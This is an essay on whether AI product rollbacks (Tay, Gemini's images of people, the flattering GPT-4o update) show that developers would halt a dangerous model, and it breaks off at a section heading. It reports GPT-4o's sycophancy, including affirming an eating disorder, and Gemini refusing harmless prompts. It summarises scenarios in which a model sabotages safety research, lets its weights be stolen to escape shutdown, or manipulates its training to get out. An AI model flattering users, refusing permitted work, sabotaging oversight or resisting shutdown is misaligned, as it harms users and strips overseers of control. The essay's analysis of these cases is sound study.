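# AI Product Rollbacks and Pauses as Evidence That Developers Will Halt

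## What is the argument that past reversals show developers will halt?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes pull a system back after it goes wrong. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, Google paused Gemini's images of people in 2024, and OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. Each of these was a halt, in the broad sense of any decision to stop, withdraw or hold back an AI system or its development, and each company lost fairly little by it. People disagree about whether such reversals predict that a developer would halt when it had much more to lose. For example, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, might see signs that its newest model is dangerous when stopping would mean losing its lead, the few months that separate it from its nearest rival.

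*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a developer deciding whether to halt. An invented American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human. Some 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Tests then show that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, almost as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting deception and AI takeover as topics. The safety team asks to freeze Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3 as the fallback version, an earlier or lesser system that can do the work in the meantime. The leadership is interested, but the probes also give false alarms, all the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese competitor is two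 months behind. Even after a whistleblower leaks the team's memo and government officials join the company's management, the chief executive proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with more safety training and closer monitoring.

From there the story has one ending in which OpenBrain races on, which its writers found more plausible, and another in which it slows down. The halt matters because a fast takeover, in which a rapidly self-improving AI system gains decisive power within days to months, can happen only if the developer fails to stop or stops too late. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a halt that comes too late. The American president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, the stored numbers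 that make up a trained model. Agent-4 then spreads the weights until any government with enough computing power can run it.

The chance that a halt prevents the takeover is the product of three probabilities: that the developer notices a warning sign (evidence that a system may be dangerous, seen before the worst harm happens), that it stops once it has noticed, and that stopping at that point still works. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 0.36. If the developer were certain to stop once it noticed, the result would rise only to 0.4. A record of past halts is evidence about the second probability. A strong enough record would count against the fast takeover, but only as far as the chances of noticing and of stopping in time allow.

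### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument from reversals has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Companies have reversed quickly after their AI systems failed. Two things test this premise: what happened in the cases of Tay, Gemini and GPT-4o, and how often companies withdraw an AI product at all when it goes wrong.
2. Nobody forced them to. The same cases test this one, since they show who was pressing the company and with what.
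3. The motives behind those reversals will still operate when the danger is greater. Here the tests are how much a cheap reversal reveals about a costly one, how a halt during a fast takeover would differ in other ways, what OpenAI and Anthropic gave up when they held systems back in 2026, and whether the companies' own rules commit them to a costly halt.
4. Therefore developers will halt when a system threatens a catastrophe.

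The argument relies on voluntary reversals because one made under a court order would reveal little about the company. It depends even more on the companies' motives. The most appealing version says that a company that withdraws a chatbot for being offensive will surely withdraw one that might kill people. Greater danger does give a developer more reason to stop. But what the developer gives up by halting, whether revenue, users, research time or its lead, can grow too, because the capabilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. The main disagreement is over whether the reasons to halt grow faster than the losses from halting.

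### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has come closest to making this argument in public. In a post on X in September 2026, the opening of which appears in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his reasons, which are that users will not want agents that disregard their instructions and that a company whose system causes harm faces liability. As evidence he cited Meta, which had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and had not asked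 any other lab to do the same.

Meta's delay is better evidence than Tay, because Meta plausibly lost users and revenue by waiting several months, whereas Microsoft lost neither by taking down a day-old chatbot. Still, the account comes from Meta's own chief executive, who gave it while arguing against outside restraint. Zuckerberg's words "and for us" also make the example less relevant to OpenBrain, since he describes a case in which safety and the company's interest favored the same decision, and at OpenBrain they conflict. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, relies on the same alignment of interests when he says, as ETV Bharat reported, that market pressure will hold companies to account.

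Defenders of gradual release reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They say that if developers release systems of slowly increasing strength, failures will come while they are still small, and people will notice and fix them. Boaz Barak, who is affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard but was writing in a personal capacity, gives reasons to expect that people will notice in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory. He cannot rule out a path like the one in *AI 2027*, but he expects warning signs along it because present models show what he calls bounded misalignment. By this he means that a model may cheat at its task or overdo it, but by and large it does not pretend to do the task while pursuing some unrelated aim of its own. A developer can therefore set one model to watch another without fearing that the two will collude. Barak grants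 that scheming might emerge as models grow more capable, so he wants monitoring throughout training. All of this makes it more likely that a developer would see the danger, but better monitoring has little bearing on whether the developer would then give up its lead.

Those who reject the argument mostly accept that developers have reversed course before. In a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes about how the world could stumble into an AI catastrophe, Holden Karnofsky describes people testing AI systems and reacting when early problems arise. In his account this isn't enough, because it is unusually hard to measure whether an AI system is safe and developers have strong incentives to scale up and deploy as fast as they can. On this view, a developer could respond to every problem it sees and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

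In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) discussed Tay alongside Galactica, a language model for science that Meta pulled because it made things up. They conceded that shutdown is not an uncommon response when a model malfunctions, but they worried about how new both systems were. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on either. Withdrawing a model on which many other firms have built products would break those products and might send customers to a competitor, so customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would push against it. This was a forecast in 2023, but if it is right, the motives that led developers to withdraw models in the old cases could weaken just as the stakes rise.

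Senior people at the frontier developers hold views somewhere in between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to promising a halt. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. He also thinks that broader interventions are required. Such a promise is hard to keep because, according to the same essay, OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and Pachocki believes there is no other way to remain at the frontier.

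Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes a slower pace, which he distinguishes from halting training, and wants companies to coordinate on it so that nobody has to sacrifice commercial advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This is close to the conclusion of the argument from reversals, and it comes from the head of a company that would have to act on it. But his condition for stopping concerns AI development as a whole, whereas OpenBrain's safety team has only a handful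 of ambiguous test results about one model.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that roughly 1,337 people, including senior staff from all the major Western labs, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Employees who were sure that their company would halt alone would have less reason to sign, although a signatory might just want every developer to slow down at once.

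### What there is to halt

Karnofsky and Zuckerberg could both be right about the cases they have in mind, because "halting" covers acts of very different size. From the smallest to the largest, these are the things that can stop:

- A feature, while the rest of the product carries on. Google did this when it paused Gemini's images of people.
- An update. OpenAI undid the flattering GPT-4o by rollback, which means replacing a released version with an earlier one.
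- A product. Microsoft took the whole of Tay offline.
- A release. A developer can delay a model that the public does not yet have, as Meta did with Muse, or cancel it for good.
- A training run, or other work on a model still in development. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused parts of the development of its model Astra, though it still planned to release it; Axios thought this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.
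- All frontier development, which no company can stop by itself. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The three famous cases sit on the three lowest rungs. O'Brien and colleagues list even smaller measures that would fall below them: banning single users, capping the number of prompts, filtering outputs, and limiting how far a model may act by itself. At the top of the ladder, much of the debate is about slowing development rather than stopping it. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, repeats an earlier company statement raising the possibility that "the whole field should slow development" as systems approach recursive self-improvement. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace counts even a general fall in funding that slowed progress as slowing down dangerous AI.

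For a takeover, how drastic the reversal is matters less than where the model is running. A developer trains a model, uses it internally, and perhaps later sells access to it. Withdrawing it from sale doesn't stop the training or the internal use. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 is never on the market. The public first hears of it through a leak, and the worried researchers ask for an end to its internal use. The danger can begin even earlier, during training, where a product recall would have no effect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that Barak summarises, an AI system named Sable manipulates its own training to reinforce its wish to escape, and only afterwards gets copies of itself out.

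A company can withdraw a product and still continue development internally. In the AI Futures Project scenario with several competing companies, a firm called NeuroMorph takes its model Neuro-2 off the market immediately after a software change made by the model leads to the deaths of four hospital patients. It also raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. It then trains a successor and cannot rule out that the misalignment has only become harder to see, but uses the successor internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. An outside observer listing reversals would count NeuroMorph as a developer that halted. The story is fiction and isn't evidence about real firms, but every step in it is compatible with the record that the argument cites.

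A developer that cancels a release may be showing restraint, but it still has its strongest model and can use it to speed up work on the next one. Zuckerberg has complained that some labs train more advanced models and then do not release them, which he called "quite dangerous", as reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. His remedy is wide access, but one can share the concern without accepting that remedy.

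Unlike a product recall, a halt to internal use of AI agents would take research time from the developer from the first day. Fortune (2026) reported that several internal teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with problems because AI agents now handle much of that work. The dependence is partial for now. OpenAI says people there still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A developer that halted internal use would also be acting without the pressure from annoyed users that follows a public failure, unless someone leaked the reason.

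## Why did Microsoft take Tay offline and Google pause Gemini's images of people?

Microsoft and Google each acted after embarrassing output from a new AI product had spread widely on social media. Their public explanations afterwards make it possible to reconstruct fairly closely what failed, how quickly they reacted and what they gave up by doing so.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of a young American woman, on Twitter, where anyone with an account could talk to it. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, describes it as a research project by Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Twitterbot Tay could be the future for Microsoft* (2016), the researchers wanted to know whether a bot could captivate Americans aged 18 to 24 "for entertainment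 purposes". They had some reason for confidence, because Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident.

Tay adapted its replies to what people wrote to it, so users partly controlled its behavior. A user who wrote "repeat after me" could also make Tay post almost anything, and many of the offensive tweets were produced this way. The public never learned whether Microsoft had built in this behavior or Tay had picked it up from its conversations. Tay composed other offensive tweets itself. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours of the launch, Tay had gone from parroting users to generating racially and politically charged conversations.

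Microsoft had foreseen some trouble and given Tay safe, canned answers on a few subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Such answers help when a user names a listed subject, but do little against a crowd trying everything it can think of to make a bot post something vile. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That seems to be true, though it is also the explanation most favorable to Microsoft. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy found the behavior understandable, since Tay was copying deliberately offensive users and Microsoft had not taught it what was inappropriate.

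Anyone could see the problem because all of Tay's tweets were public. Microsoft first deleted some of the worst ones. This was a smaller step than a halt, and it was hard to keep up when Tay was posting an average of about 100 tweets a minute. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft suspended Tay entirely, but this didn't affect Bing, anything the company sold, or its plans for other chatbots. On 30 March, a week after Tay's launch, chief executive Satya Nadella gave the keynote at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, where the company presented conversation with bots as a new platform for software.

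Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in a blog post on 25 March 2016, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, that the company was deeply sorry for the tweets and that they did not represent what it stood for. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent". Lee named no test that Tay would have to pass, and Microsoft alone would judge whether it was confident enough.

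Tay's account became public again by mistake five days later, on the morning of the keynote. It got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because the tweets mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of its followers, who numbered more than 200,000 according to Fortune (2016). Tay also claimed to be smoking marijuana in front of the police. Microsoft then made the account private. In a statement that appears in The Independent's *TayTweets*, the company confirmed that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing and that Tay remained offline while it made adjustments. The second incident did little harm, but it shows that a company can sincerely decide to halt a system and still accidentally release it again within a week because it kept working with it internally.

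Microsoft never relaunched Tay, although The Christian Science Monitor had thought a return likely. In December 2016, about nine months after the shutdown, it released a successor called Zo, first on the messaging app Kik. Zo was far more guarded. By 2018 a Quartz journalist found that it refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, though it would discuss Christianity. It still embarrassed Microsoft in July 2017, when it told one reporter that the Qur'an was violent and another that Windows was spyware. Microsoft kept Zo running after these remarks and retired it in stages during 2019. Zo's offensive remarks were much milder than Tay's and far fewer, so it would be unfair to call this a lapse, but Microsoft did not treat every offensive remark by a chatbot as a reason to halt.

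Microsoft lost little by taking Tay offline. Tay brought in no money and was too new for anyone to depend on it, so Microsoft gave up only the rest of an experiment and what it would have learned from more conversations. The failure itself did more harm because it led to a public apology and a week of mocking headlines, with a second round on the day of the keynote. Leaving Tay online would have quickly made that harm worse.

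### Gemini's images of people

On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to Bard, the chatbot it renamed Gemini a week later. According to Google's *Bard’s latest updates*, the feature was free and available in English in most countries. It used the image model Imagen 2. The Decoder reported that Google had excluded the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for the time being and that users had to be over 18. It also noted that OpenAI, by contrast, required a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription.

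At the launch, Google said it had taken steps to limit violent, offensive and sexually explicit content and to avoid images of named people. The Star's *Google suspends Gemini AI chatbot’s ability to generate pictures of people* (2024) reports that earlier studies had shown image generators can amplify the racial and gender stereotypes in their training data. Such a generator might draw nearly every doctor as a man. To counter this, Google tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures, but the tuning went wrong.

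In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February 2024, the day after the pause, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, named two faults. One was in the tuning that made Gemini show a range of people. It was meant for open requests, since someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want all of them to be of one ethnicity. But Google had failed to account for requests where a range is clearly wrong, so Gemini varied those as well. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* lists results including Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era.

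The other fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He thought a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, but Michigan Public reported that Gemini often failed to fulfill requests for images of white people. Each fault made the other look worse, because someone who had just seen a Black Founding Father and was then refused an image of a white family would find it easy to believe that Google had planned both.

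Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, thought that nobody at Google had meant to produce such pictures. He attributed the error to the software guardrails on top of the model and called it a fixable, technical problem. If he was right, this also made the pause easier, because Google could block one kind of request without changing the underlying model.

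Users noticed the problem first, as they had with Tay. Fortune (2024) reproduced several of their posts on X from 21 February, including one from a man who had made a game of his failed attempts to get a picture of a white man. Google apologized that day for "inaccuracies" in historical images and announced the pause on the morning of 22 February. The faulty feature had been available for three weeks by then, but Google acted within days of the screenshots spreading. In his post, Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before images of people would return, but he did not explain why testing before the launch had missed the problem.

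No court or regulator ordered Google to pause the images, but it was under more than ordinary customer pressure and could expect real trouble in Washington if it did nothing. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that the story had reached the cover of the New York Post, that Republicans in the House of Representatives had reposted it with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and that a hearing in Congress seemed likely at some point.

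Google paused only Gemini's images of people. Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash* noted that users could still make pictures of animals and other subjects. The rest of the Gemini app kept running, as did Search, which Raghavan described as separate. Google also did not suspend Gemini Business and Gemini Enterprise, two paid plans for companies that it had started selling on 21 February, the day before the pause. Google's *Release updates* (2025), a dated list of changes to the app, shows that Google steadily added features and models over the following months. It gave paying users its newer model Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, brought the mobile app to Europe in June and added a faster model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in July.

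Gemini's written answers had also caused offense. Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, the chatbot replied that it was difficult to say, and Albergotti reports that another answer equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Google switched off images of people, an optional extra, but in the same week and under the same criticism it kept the chatbot, its main product, running while it worked on the answers. Michigan Public found soon afterwards that the chatbot answered the question about Stalin sensibly. There may have been a good technical reason for the difference, since a few bad answers are easier to correct than a fault that affects every picture of a person. Even so, the choice is what one would expect from a company that weighs what it would lose by halting.

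On 27 February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff about Gemini. In the memo, which Albergotti published in full, he admitted that Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias, and called this "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, more thorough evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. These changes to how Google released products might have prevented the next embarrassment, but they did not include a slower pace. In the same memo Pichai told employees to build on the company's recent AI announcements, among them a model that could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. Albergotti read the episode as a sign of how fast Google was now moving, because competition in generative AI had forced a large and slow company to speed up.

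The pause lasted much longer than Google had expected. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said at a conference in Barcelona on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", RTÉ reported. Pichai was more cautious, writing in his memo that the teams would keep working "for however long it takes".

The first users waited six months to get images of people back. On 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would start to return over the coming days, using a new model called Imagen 3. Early access, in English only, went to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the app, and to the two business plans. Gemini would not make photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google updates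 AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024), only paying subscribers could now make pictures of people. In February, everyone with access to the image tool had been able to make them for free.

The rollout seems to have been slow even for subscribers, because Google did not list images of people for Gemini Advanced in its release notes until 9 October. Customers with a Gemini add-on for Workspace, Google's office software, followed on 21 October. Free users waited about a year in total. 9to5Google reported in early 2025 that Google aimed to finish restoring the feature in the Gemini app by 1 March. That February, Li found it working on some free accounts but not on others (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

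This delay counts somewhat in Google's favor. The outcry had died down long before August, and a company that cared only about headlines could have brought the feature back in April with a few crude fixes. Google apparently waited for a new model and more testing. But waiting was easy, because Google lost little while the feature was off.

### Alphabet's share price and the cost of pausing

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.4% in the days after Google announced the pause, and the company's market value dropped from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, which used data from Dow Jones, put the loss at $96.9 billion, a figure often mentioned in connection with the pause. The market as a whole hardly moved over the same period, with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite,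 which contains many technology companies, down 0.6%.

Someone who took this as the price of pausing would conclude that Google gave up nearly $97 billion for the sake of accurate pictures, which would make it one of the most expensive halts in the history of the industry. But the fall mixes two losses. One is the loss from the failure, meaning the drop that Alphabet would have suffered if Google had left the feature on. The other is whatever the pause added to that loss or took away from it. If F stands for the loss from the failure and P for the effect of the pause, then, leaving other news aside,

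fall in value = F + P

and the stock market reveals only the sum. Suppose that Alphabet would have lost $110 billion if Google had kept producing the pictures while politicians and newspapers collected them. Then P is 96.9 − 110, or −13.1, and pausing saved the company $13.1 billion. If F was $90 billion instead, pausing cost $6.9 billion. Both values of F are invented, and the share price fits either of them equally well.

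Other evidence suggests that P was small or negative. Most of the fall came on Monday 26 February, when the shares closed 4.5% down at $138.75, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. The newspaper put that day's loss at about $70 billion and Bloomberg put it at $80 billion. The higher figure fits better, since 4.5% of a company worth about $1.8 trillion is roughly $81 billion. Google had announced the pause the previous Thursday morning, so investors had already had Thursday and Friday to react. On Monday they learned from Hassabis that the feature would stay off for some weeks, but it is hard to believe that a few more weeks without a free feature would reduce Google's value by $80 billion.

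Commentators at the time blamed the fall in Alphabet's market value on Gemini's failure. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) interpreted the fall as a sign of how much investors cared whether Alphabet could get AI right at all, and The Asia Business Daily attributed it to the spreading controversy over the errors. On this reading, investors had lost some confidence in Google's competence, and would have done so whether or not the company paused the feature. They may even have found the pause reassuring. A fall in market value is also a poor measure of what a company has given up, because it reflects shareholders' expectations, which can change.

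Google has published no estimate of what it lost directly by pausing Gemini's images of people, but the amount was probably trivial for Alphabet, whose operations had generated more than $100 billion in cash the year before, according to BNN Bloomberg. Google switched off only part of a free, English-only feature that was three weeks old and had never been offered in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. Some users elsewhere presumably took their requests to a competitor. The engineers who worked "around the clock", in Pichai's words, were certainly expensive, but Google would have needed them to repair the tuning even if it had left the feature on.

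### What the two halts have in common

Microsoft and Google both halted because of public embarrassment. Outsiders found the faults and could prove them with a screenshot. Anyone could see what was wrong with a tweet denying the Holocaust or a picture of a dark-skinned Nazi soldier, so neither company had to argue internally about whether the problem was real. Each additional hour or day online would have produced more such material, so a company would have halted whether it was worried only about its reputation or about offending people.

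Microsoft and Google also withdrew products that were free and, for them, minor. Tay was a research group's experiment. Images of people were one part of one feature in an app built mainly for conversation, and Google left the chat feature running even though some of its responses were embarrassing too. Microsoft could wait about nine months before releasing a successor to Tay, and Google could leave its free users without pictures of people for a year. Neither company needed a fallback version to serve customers in the meantime.

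Neither company had to interrupt its main business, which was software and cloud services for Microsoft and the world's largest digital advertising business for Alphabet. Both also continued to develop AI at full speed, and Microsoft promoted bots on the same day it shut Tay down for the second time. When Bing Chat, a chatbot closer to one of Microsoft's established products, misbehaved in 2023, Microsoft restricted it but kept it online.

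## Why did OpenAI release and then withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update?

The model that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 was central to its business, unlike Tay or Gemini's images of people. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. An update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval even if that meant flattering them or agreeing with something false or harmful. OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version within about five days of starting to release it.

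Some of the results were funny. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that a user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The software developer Simon Willison collected a worse example in his blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), in which the model declared a plan to sell excrement on a stick to be genius. Other replies could have hurt someone. Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior* describes the model telling a user who had given up medication for a spiritual journey that it was proud of them. When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according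 to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

### How the update made the model flatter people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the fullest account of the causes. To make an update, engineers start with a model pretrained on very large amounts of data and train it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. Then they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a scoring system rates the model's responses to prompts and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals with different weights. These can reflect whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

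For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w and the thumbs signal has the remaining 1 − w, the scores are

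honest answer = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)

flattering answer = 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

Training favors the honest answer when w is above 0.625, where the two scores are equal, and flattery when w is below it. Lowering w from 0.8 to 0.7 does no visible harm, since the honest answer still scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. A second change of the same size lowers w to 0.6, and flattery then scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Something like this may be why each of OpenAI's changes looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

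The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the employees who investigated the failure at the time attributed it mostly to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. According to the same report, people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with contributing to big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. If they were right, the model's tendency to please users was closely related to what made people come back, so OpenAI couldn't treat it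 as a simple defect.

### The warning before the launch

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. A version that staff called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

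OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch in a "vibe check" meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI then had to choose between favorable measurements and the impressions of some of its testers. It launched HH because users who had tried it seemed to like it. In its statement of 2 May, OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who had noticed a problem its other tests had missed.

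Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate, since a Slack conversation is not a formal objection. If the employees are right, the team had identified the problem before the launch, and the warning was stronger than OpenAI described.

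The formal tests could not have settled the question. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company did not test models for sycophancy before launch. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. A flattering model will probably do well on all three measures. They also resembled the reward signal that had helped make HH flattering, so its good results may have been partly due to the flattery. Someone reading the results without the testers' comments would have concluded that the update was a success.

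OpenAI had reasons to check more carefully for sycophancy. Its Model Spec discouraged it, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In March 2025, about a month before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it. Commenting on OpenAI's statement, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

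OpenAI would have lost very little by holding HH back. GPT-4o already worked, and the company expected the update to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. OpenAI would have delayed these improvements for some weeks while its engineers tried another mix of rewards. It would also have missed whatever extra use HH brought, which may have mattered more because the company was trying hard to grow.

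In OpenAI's defense, the testers were complaining about the model's manner, and nobody is known to have warned of serious harm. A company might ignore a vague complaint about tone and still act on a vague sign of catastrophe. But the episode does show how a company can fail to act on a correct warning without anyone wanting to do harm, because the warning rested on testers' impressions while the people who favored launching had numbers to support them.

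### Five days in April

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Altman announced it on X that day, writing that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", and users began complaining almost at once. The company watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the flattery because it did not require retraining or replacing the model. On Monday 28 April the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Staff also met that day at the San Francisco headquarters to find the cause. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking that they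 needed to solve the problem very quickly.

This was a fast response for a service of ChatGPT's size, and OpenAI deserves some credit for its unusually detailed explanation afterwards. The rollback was also easy. OpenAI could return to the version the same users had been using until a few days earlier, so ChatGPT never had to go offline and subscribers kept what they were paying for. The most vocal users hated the update and were posting more and more examples of its flattery, so withdrawing it would both please customers and limit the embarrassment. OpenAI gave up HH's improvements, but it could include them in a later update.

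OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, making it the default again for hundreds of millions of people, even though GG was sycophantic too. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's own statement does not mention this trade-off. It describes GG as having "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH.

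If this account is correct, OpenAI reversed as far as it could without giving up much and stopped where going further would have made its product worse. The company may also have thought that GG's flattery was tolerable and that it could soon fix it. Still, this was the only point in April when removing more of the problem would have meant a noticeable loss of capabilities, and OpenAI chose to keep them.

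In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. According to the release notes, the reason was an increase in content flags detected by automated monitoring, not a public outcry. This supports the view that developers will act on internal evidence, at least when they have a clear measurement and can easily restore the previous version. In April, OpenAI could easily restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but the testers had no clear measurement to support their case.

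### Users bring GPT-4o back

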